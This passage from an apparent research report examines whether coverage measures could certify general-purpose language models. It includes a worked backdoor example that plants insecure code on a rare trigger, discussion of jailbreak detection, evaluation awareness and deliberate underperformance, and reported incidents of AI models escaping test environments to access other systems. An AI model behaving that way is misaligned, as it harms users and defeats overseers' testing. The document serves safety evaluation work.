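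Xie and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for bad answers, and found more of them than with three other search methods. The average success rate on LLaMA2-7B was 76 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the alternatives. However, the search altered questions by deleting, inserting and swapping words. Ren and colleagues rejected word swaps for their own experiments because "I saw a man with a telescope" and "I saw a telescope with a man" mean different things. Some of the bad answers from Xie's search may have been reasonable replies to questions whose meaning had changed.

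### Ordinary prompts and attack prompts

Zhou and colleagues asked whether coverage distinguishes ordinary prompts from attack prompts, which people design to get harmful content out of a model that would normally refuse. They tested four models with between 125 million and 27 billion weights. They started with a baseline of 1,500 ordinary prompts and replaced 500 of them with prompts of another kind. The table gives the resulting change in neuron coverage as a percentage of baseline coverage, averaged over the four models.

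| Replacement for 500 ordinary prompts | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Attack prompts | +10.7 | −0.5 |

In the attention layers, neuron coverage changed as a tester would want, falling when prompts repeated one another and rising under attacks. In the feed-forward layers, attacks made almost no difference to coverage. The results also depended on the depth of the layer. In the larger models, the difference in coverage between attacks and paraphrases shrank as the model wrote more of its answer.

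Other criteria did worse. The number of top-k patterns (combinations of the most active units) rose by 33 per cent whether Zhou and colleagues added 500 paraphrases or 500 attacks to the baseline. Almost every prompt produced a new pattern, so the measure mostly reflected the number of prompts.

Even the favourable result may not reflect harmful behaviour. The largest rise in attention-layer coverage, 18 per cent, occurred in Pythia-12B, which had no safety training for an attack to defeat. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacks' unusual templates and instructions may explain the rise in such models. If so, a harmless prompt with an equally unusual form might have raised coverage just as much.

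The same signal can still be useful while a model is running. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the number of active units in each attention layer, and it distinguished ordinary prompts from attacks with an average accuracy of 93.6 per cent across three models. But on Pythia-12B, it wrongly flagged as attacks about 18 per cent of ordinary questions from a collection not used in training.

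### Errors and harmless changes

Ren and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether coverage tracks errors. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made two slightly altered versions of each. One change, such as a misspelt word, left the model's answer the same, and the other made it wrong. If coverage tracks errors, adding the texts that the model got wrong should raise it much more than adding those that left the answer the same.

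Across all the criteria and models, the errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless changes did. In the family of models that includes Llama-2, for example, the harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 points and the errors by 22.1. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to something about the errors, but far too weakly to help a tester find them.

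Coverage tracked variety better than it tracked faults. On classification tasks, it ranked sets of texts in the expected order of diversity in 26 of 33 cases, and in the expected order of balance between categories in 30 of 33. The diversity test compared real texts with sets made by altering a few texts many times, a design that Kim and colleagues have criticised. Still, the overall pattern matches the one for image networks.

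Using coverage to guide test generation helped a little. Random alterations produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. Alterations guided by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference well within chance, and those guided by three criteria together produced 2,045. The largest model in the study had 7 billion weights, and Ren and colleagues expect the computation needed for such measurements to grow substantially with model size.

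Some criteria are already impractical for general-purpose models because of the computing resources they need. Boundary coverage, for example, requires the range of values each unit takes across the training data. Ren and colleagues could work with training sets for narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories, but Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal activity from 8,000 prompts, which they estimated were 0.0002 per cent of the training data.

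### Covering only what concerns safety

Most of a language model's activity has nothing to do with any particular hazard. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure only the part related to harmful requests. They run a small set of such requests through the model and use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main directions in which the activity varies. A new prompt's score on direction j is

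fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀),

where h(x) is the prompt's activity in one layer, μ₀ is the average activity for the harmful requests, and vⱼ is the direction. Coverage depends on which directions, and which combinations of them, the tests activate.

Wei and colleagues report that this measure increases with effective attack prompts but not with harmless or repetitive ones, a distinction that neuron-level criteria failed to make. It also reduces hundreds of thousands of values to a short list. But the list comes from requests already collected. If none of them concern a certain hazard, the measure may have no direction for it, and tests that omit the hazard would then show no gap in coverage. Input coverage has the same weakness.

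*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures coverage of written requirements instead of internal activity. Suppose a prompt requires a model to answer in French and never to quote prices. A test covers the second requirement if emphasising that requirement in the prompt makes the model assign the test a higher probability. The requirements have a clear meaning because a person wrote them, but the measure relies on how the model interprets them, and it can't reveal behaviour that isn't mentioned in any requirement.

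### Splitting activity into features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to keep the measurement inside the model and still give its elements a meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network, trained on the activity of one layer. The autoencoder that Byun and Rayadurgam used compressed images into a few numbers. A sparse one usually expands a layer's activity into a longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the two steps as

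z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the layer's activity, z is the list of features, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features. Legal text adds (1, 0) to the activity, French adds (0, 1) and poetry adds (1, 1). If the activity is (2, 0), the only active feature is legal text. If it is (2, 2), the text could be poetry, or both legal and French. Favouring fewer features leads to poetry, which is usually a sensible guess but would be wrong for a French contract.

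To name a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly and ask another language model what they have in common. Feature coverage then has the same form as neuron coverage. Following the definition in *Less is Enough* (2026), a feature is active when its value exceeds a threshold δ, so for a set of tests T

FC(T) = |{i : zᵢ(x) > δ for some x ∈ T}| / (number of features).

### Gaps that people can read

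In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) applied a graded version of this measure to Llama 3.1 8B. They ran ten standard benchmarks through the model and recorded how strongly each of more than 45,000 features responded. They classed 314 features, about 1 per cent, as missing from all ten benchmarks. Many of these concerned the law or the model's discussion of itself and its instructions. One of the least covered features had a label about keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play.

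Learning that a feature labelled as role-play never activated is much more useful than learning that unit 217 never switched on. A tester can read the label, decide whether role-play matters for the product, and write a conversation about it. Feature coverage therefore restores some traceable meaning, the second of the five conditions for an informative gap. The restoration is only partial because the label is a guess made after training, whereas a programmer writes a condition for a reason that existed before the code.

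Many gaps will also be irrelevant to a particular benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which features mattered to each benchmark, and the share it judged relevant ranged from 4.9 to 34.5 per cent.

*Qwen-Scope* provides evidence that feature coverage tracks the variety of a test set. It measures how quickly the questions in each of 17 benchmarks stop activating new features. This measure agreed closely with how few questions were enough to rank 26 versions of a model (a rank correlation of about 0.85). Both measures tend to rise with the size of the benchmark, which may account for some of the agreement. A comparison of two mathematics benchmarks is easier to interpret. The harder one activated 63 per cent of the easier one's features, while the easier one activated only 10 per cent of the harder one's.

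### What the percentage depends on

The number of features depends on the researchers' choices as well as the model. For one model with 48 layers, the Qwen team trained two sets of dictionaries, one with about 32,000 features per layer and the other with about 131,000. A tester would have to cover 1.6 million features with the first set and 6.3 million with the second. The number of decisions in an ACAS Xu network's code was just as arbitrary.

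Choosing a dictionary's size does not determine which features it will contain. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points contain substantially different features. Later work suggests that the features that vary between dictionaries contribute little to the reconstruction, but a tester who finds a coverage gap should still check whether it also appears in a second dictionary.

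A gap can also result from a fault in the dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) treats "dead" features, which never activate on any input in its evaluation, as a sign of a training problem. A tester could spend days looking for a prompt that activates one. Coverage also varied by layer in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), where thousands of prompts activated more than 99 per cent of the features in some first-layer dictionaries but a smaller share in deeper layers.

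The most serious limit is that the dictionary never captures all of the model's activity. Researchers measure the loss by replacing the real activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. Activity that the dictionary misses has no feature, so it can't show up as a gap in coverage. The omissions are also systematic, because a dictionary can't reliably recover a concept that was absent or extremely rare in the text used to train it, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

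Coverage could therefore miss unintended function, such as a backdoor. An attacker would choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text, a counterpart to the white square in Usman and colleagues' experiment. A dictionary trained on ordinary text would probably have no feature for that trigger, so the coverage report would look complete despite the backdoor.

### Whether an active feature does anything

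Feature coverage shows that a feature became active but not that it affected the answer, so it is closer to statement coverage than to MC/DC.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the output by changing the feature directly. If d is the feature's direction, they replace the activity h with h + αd, where a positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The Qwen team tried this on an English prompt whose reply had drifted into Chinese. They found a strongly active feature for Chinese, suppressed it, and got a reply entirely in English. The two runs resemble an independence pair, because one feature was changed and the outcome changed too. But the team produced the second run by editing the model's internal activity, and there may be no prompt that would produce the same activity.

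Doing this for millions of features would be slow, so researchers are looking for faster methods. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to work out which words a feature makes more likely, and checks whether those words are related. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour from their connections to later layers.

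A feature can also have the wrong effect. To address this, Bohacek and colleagues score each feature by averaging the model's marks, weighted by how strongly each question activates the feature. If a feature has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, its score is 3/4. Developers can use low scores to decide where to look, but a low score doesn't show that the feature caused the errors. For example, a football feature could score badly because the football questions also involved difficult arithmetic. The method also needs an answer key, so it suits benchmarks better than real conversations, most of which don't have one.

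One correct answer involving a feature is also weak evidence that the next will be correct. A model may handle a feature for medical doses correctly in a question about adults and wrongly in one about infants, so the assumption that an element behaves the same way in every case is no safer for features than for neurons.

### How complete a dictionary can be

A feature-coverage figure of 100 per cent would be most informative if the dictionary accounted for everything the model does. No dictionary does this yet, and some researchers now concentrate on more immediate uses. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one team's shift in focus to testable tasks that bear on safety problems in today's models.

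Another approach translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic trained its Claude models to do this with a method called natural language autoencoders. The company says that tools that describe a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

The plain-language descriptions these tools produce can be easier to understand than a feature's label, and each can apply to a whole passage. But they don't come with a list of everything else the model could have represented, so a tester has no total from which to calculate a percentage and can't name what the tests have missed.

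## Whether coverage could support certification of a general-purpose model

A certifier who wanted coverage evidence for a general-purpose model would have to choose a measure, probably of units or features, and set a figure that the tests must reach. The best argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Behavioural tests, which look only at a model's answers, sample a tiny part of what it can do.
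2. The model's internal structure shows what those tests missed.
3. A fixed number lets an outside auditor judge how thorough the tests were.

### Whether the premises hold

The number of possible prompts is only part of why the first premise is true. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10²⁵⁰ forms, but a tester can still estimate an average from a comparatively small sample. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a tester who saw no failure in 30 million randomly chosen conversations, which a large developer could run, could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations of that kind would fail.

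Two problems remain however many conversations the tester runs. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised this in a review of an earlier risk report from Anthropic. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. (An alignment assessment looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.)

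The second premise depends on the five conditions for an informative gap. Units and features are both separable elements. Features also have some traceable meaning, although a dictionary of features never captures all of a model's activity.

The assumption that a model behaves uniformly within an element is harder to defend, partly because of the first premise. Small samples are a serious problem only if a model's behaviour varies unpredictably between prompts. If it does, a good answer to one prompt that activates a feature is weak evidence about the next prompt that activates it. A finer criterion could, for example, require tests for every pair of features in a layer. The smaller Qwen dictionaries have about 32,000 features per layer, or roughly 500 million pairs, and the model could still behave inconsistently across prompts that activate the same pair.

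The fifth condition, an available remedy, is not met for the weights, because retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere. But a developer who finds a fault can block certain requests or keep the model out of certain uses without retraining it. This is a good answer to the objection, although people often get around a block by rewording the request.

On the third premise, auditors do need something more definite than they have now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. A coverage figure would at least be precise. It would depend on the threshold, the layer and the dictionary, but a standard could fix these, much as CAST settled what counts as a decision. The figure would then be reproducible, though Usman and colleagues' results for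 digit networks suggest that it might not mean the same thing for two different models.

The coverage figure is also used differently in aviation. At Level A, full coverage means that the team has accounted for every gap, and an auditor can read the explanations. A developer could try to do the same with a model's features. If the tests missed 1 per cent of 1.6 million features, one person spending ten minutes on each of the 16,000 gaps could review them all in under two years. That is feasible, but the reviewer would have no requirements to check the gaps against.

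### The missing specification

When a coverage tool flagged the maintenance-mode line in the wheels-up warning, an engineer could look for a requirement that justified it. A general-purpose model has no complete list of intended functions to check against. Developers publish documents about how their models should behave, but these are mostly general principles, closer to "warn the crew" than to a rule about 500 feet.

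Suppose a coverage gap involves translating recipes into Welsh. No requirement mentions this ability, which is probably harmless and useful. Aviation's definition would count both it and a backdoor as unintended functions, so the definition no longer singles out the behaviour that worries a certifier.

A general-purpose model also has no bounded operational design domain. Werner and colleagues described the domain of a collision-avoidance network in 18 rows. For a general-purpose model, the entries for topic, language and purpose would all be "any". If the model can browse the web or open files, its inputs also include text written by strangers. A tester can't calculate what share of such a domain the tests have covered. The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour concerns outputs for inputs outside the domain, so it wouldn't apply to any of the model's outputs.

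The tasks given to a general-purpose model often have no agreed right answer. A tester can check a sum or run a program to see whether it works, but a summary can be good in many different ways, and people disagree about the right answer to a moral question. Testers can use a second language model to mark the answers, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

The best reply is that a certifier can specify what a model must never do. The certifier doesn't need to know the ideal answer to every chemistry question to require that a model never help someone make a nerve agent. Paul and colleagues took a similar approach with their runway alignment system, replacing the question about a network's parts with one about harmful effects.

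Prohibitions work well when an output is dangerous in any context. But a question about how pesticides affect the nervous system could come from a farmer, a toxicologist or a poisoner, and a poisoner can split a dangerous request into several that look harmless. Engineers can list the ways the runway network's two outputs can be wrong, but not everything harmful that a language model might write. Prohibitions therefore supply part of a specification, mostly for hazards that people already recognise.

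### A model with a hidden trigger

Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training data so that the model puts a security flaw in any program it writes when the prompt mentions both Lisbon and beekeeping. The testers' prompts have activated every unit in the model and have mentioned each subject, but never both in the same prompt.

Two ReLU units are enough to produce this behaviour. Let a be 1 if the prompt mentions Lisbon and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for beekeeping. Then

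h₁ = ReLU(a − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(a − b − 0.5), and v = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25,

and the model adds the flaw when the output v is positive.

| The prompt mentions | h₁ | h₂ | v | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | Sound |
| Beekeeping only | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | Sound |
| Lisbon only | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Sound |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Flawed |

A single ordinary prompt about Lisbon switches on both hidden units, so it gives full neuron coverage. The trigger switches one of those units off and doesn't activate anything new.

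Sign-sign coverage, the neural version of MC/DC, does better here. To cover the pair formed by v and either hidden unit, a tester needs two prompts that give v opposite signs, and only the trigger makes v positive. Ordinary prompts therefore leave both pairs uncovered, and a tester who covered either pair would discover the trigger.

A large model would have more than a billion other pairs, nearly all of them probably uncovered too, so these two would be hard to notice. The table shows what a tester would learn about such a model from each kind of coverage before anyone tried the trigger.

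| What the tests cover | What the tester would learn |
|---|---|
| Inference code | Coverage is complete, or nearly so, after one prompt |
| Units | Coverage is complete |
| Units' normal ranges | Many units have gaps, and nothing links any of them to the trigger |
| Pairs of units (sign-sign) | Nearly every pair has a gap |
| Features | Lisbon and beekeeping are both covered |
| Pairs of features | Lisbon with beekeeping is missing, along with a great many other pairs |
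| Input conditions | There is a gap only if the tester listed both cities and hobbies |
| Hazards | Insecure code is covered, because some tests asked for it openly |

Covering pairs of features is the most promising of these, if the dictionary has a feature for each subject. A developer could conceivably generate a prompt for each of the 500 million pairs in a layer and scan the resulting programs for flaws.

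Random sampling might need fewer prompts than covering every pair of features. If 1 in 1,000 coding prompts mentions Lisbon and 1 in 10,000 mentions beekeeping, independently, then 1 in 10 million mentions both. About 30 million random prompts would give a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger at least once. But if each subject came up only once in a million prompts, random sampling would need about 3 trillion, and covering pairs would need far fewer. An attacker could respond by adding a third subject to the trigger, since a layer with 32,000 features has more than 5 trillion combinations of three.

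Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses this kind of danger. It uses the term "context-dependent misalignment" for misbehaviour that appears only in some situations, and has a separate claim about misalignment that someone engineers deliberately. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

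### What the EU and the US require

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

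The documentation has to give the model's architecture and number of parameters. These describe the model's structure but don't measure how much of it the tests exercised.

Neither the EU AI Act nor its Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires structural coverage. The Code, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. For models with systemic risk, its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

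In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
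- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal duties. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

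None of the four layers measures structure. The auditor judges whether a company's controls work, which is closer to auditing a bank's procedures than to inspecting a program. An auditor could ask for coverage data, but the accord doesn't call for any.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic's models

The nearest thing to a certification argument for a general-purpose model is a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version and concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

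The misalignment argument in the August 2026 report rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately bad training runs, the alignment assessment, and monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use the models.

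In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

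Unlike coverage, an argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on finding every trigger that might make a model attempt a catastrophic attack, because the model couldn't carry one out. Testers can support the argument by giving the model hard tasks and showing that it fails them, provided that it isn't failing on purpose. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and the certifier then needs evidence that the model wouldn't attempt the attack. METR found this kind of evidence inadequate.

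A coverage figure would probably not have changed METR's view. Even if Anthropic had reported that its tests activated 99 per cent of a dictionary's features, METR would still have had to ask whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

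Outside evaluators now have more access to AI developers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) observes that they have mostly tested models through external interfaces, and recommends giving them employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access. For a separate assessment of automated research, METR used a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

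This kind of access would let an auditor measure coverage inside a model, which nobody can do through a chat window. GovAI's three priorities for such assessments are the monitoring of AI agents that developers use internally, the security controls and permissions for those agents, and model alignment. Coverage could contribute to the assessment of alignment.

### Covering hazards within a safety case

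A more modest proposal is to measure coverage of hazards and threat scenarios instead of the whole model. Wei and colleagues offer a technical version, which measures the internal activity related to harmful requests. Anthropic's claim that it has considered enough threats also depends on completeness, but Anthropic judges this without calculating a percentage.

For example, an auditor could break each way a model might cause a catastrophe into steps, then check which tests exercised each step and what the results were. A gap would be easy to understand, such as the lack of a test for whether the model can copy its own weights to another computer undetected. The developer could then add a test or a safeguard for that step. This kind of coverage therefore meets the conditions of separable elements, traceable meaning and an available remedy far better than neuron coverage does.

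As with input coverage, a hazard missing from the list doesn't show up as a gap in coverage. The accord illustrates how incidents can add to such lists. It asks companies to ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino links this wording to a series of incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. In four of Anthropic's cases, Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

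Cotra objects instead that the science is too immature for structured claims. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good results on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risks, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Hazard coverage is compatible with this approach if investigators use the hazard list as a starting point. It would do harm if a company treated a completed list as proof that the model was safe.

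### Using gaps to direct further tests

Coverage could also help testers decide where to look next, without serving as a pass mark. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended this use for ordinary software. Without a required percentage, developers would have less reason to generate prompts just to raise the figure.

Evaluation awareness is a good candidate for this approach. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for "this looks like a test" that is active in every one of a developer's safety tests. In MC/DC terms, the tests have made this condition true but never false. This gap matters because the condition will usually be false in real use.

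A tester could try to close the gap by making the prompts more realistic until the feature stayed inactive, or by suppressing the feature directly. If the model then behaved worse, the earlier results were misleading. Unchanged behaviour would be only modestly reassuring, since the model might recognise tests through activity the feature doesn't capture.

Under this proposal, a developer could ignore the gaps. An auditor could address this by asking the developer to list the gaps it judged relevant and what it did about each one. That would preserve the most useful part of the aviation procedure, in which an engineer has to find out why something went untested. But the list wouldn't be enough to certify the model, because neither the auditor nor the developer would know what was missing from it.

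### Certifying an application instead of the model

Aviation regulators already approve networks for particular uses rather than in general, as in the FAA's agreement with Collins on its cruise-altitude network. An airline supplier could likewise seek approval for a particular use of a language model.

Suppose the model turns an air traffic controller's spoken instructions into commands on a cockpit display. The domain would cover standard phrases, accents and levels of radio noise. Each recording has a correct transcription, so testers have independent expected results. Ordinary code could reject any command that isn't a valid heading, altitude or speed, and the pilot would confirm each command before the aircraft acted on it. MC/DC would be informative for the code that checks the commands.

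The model might still contain a backdoor, but its effects would be limited. The model couldn't load a flawed program into the aircraft, for example, because the checking code would reject any program. It could still change "flight level 350" to "flight level 250", which is a valid command, so the safety case would depend on the pilot noticing the mistake. The supplier would also have to freeze the model, since a new version from its developer could behave differently on the same recordings.

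This proposal is the most practical of the three for aircraft, though a smaller network trained for the one task might do as well and be easier to assess. The proposal doesn't help with a general assistant, whose users value it for tasks nobody listed in advance.

EASA has not yet extended its rules to general-purpose models. Its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and gives technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the framework will cover generative AI "in the future", along with reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies and hybrid systems. EASA describes Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper as the last issue planned under its current AI roadmap. The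 announcement of that issue does not list generative AI among the added techniques.
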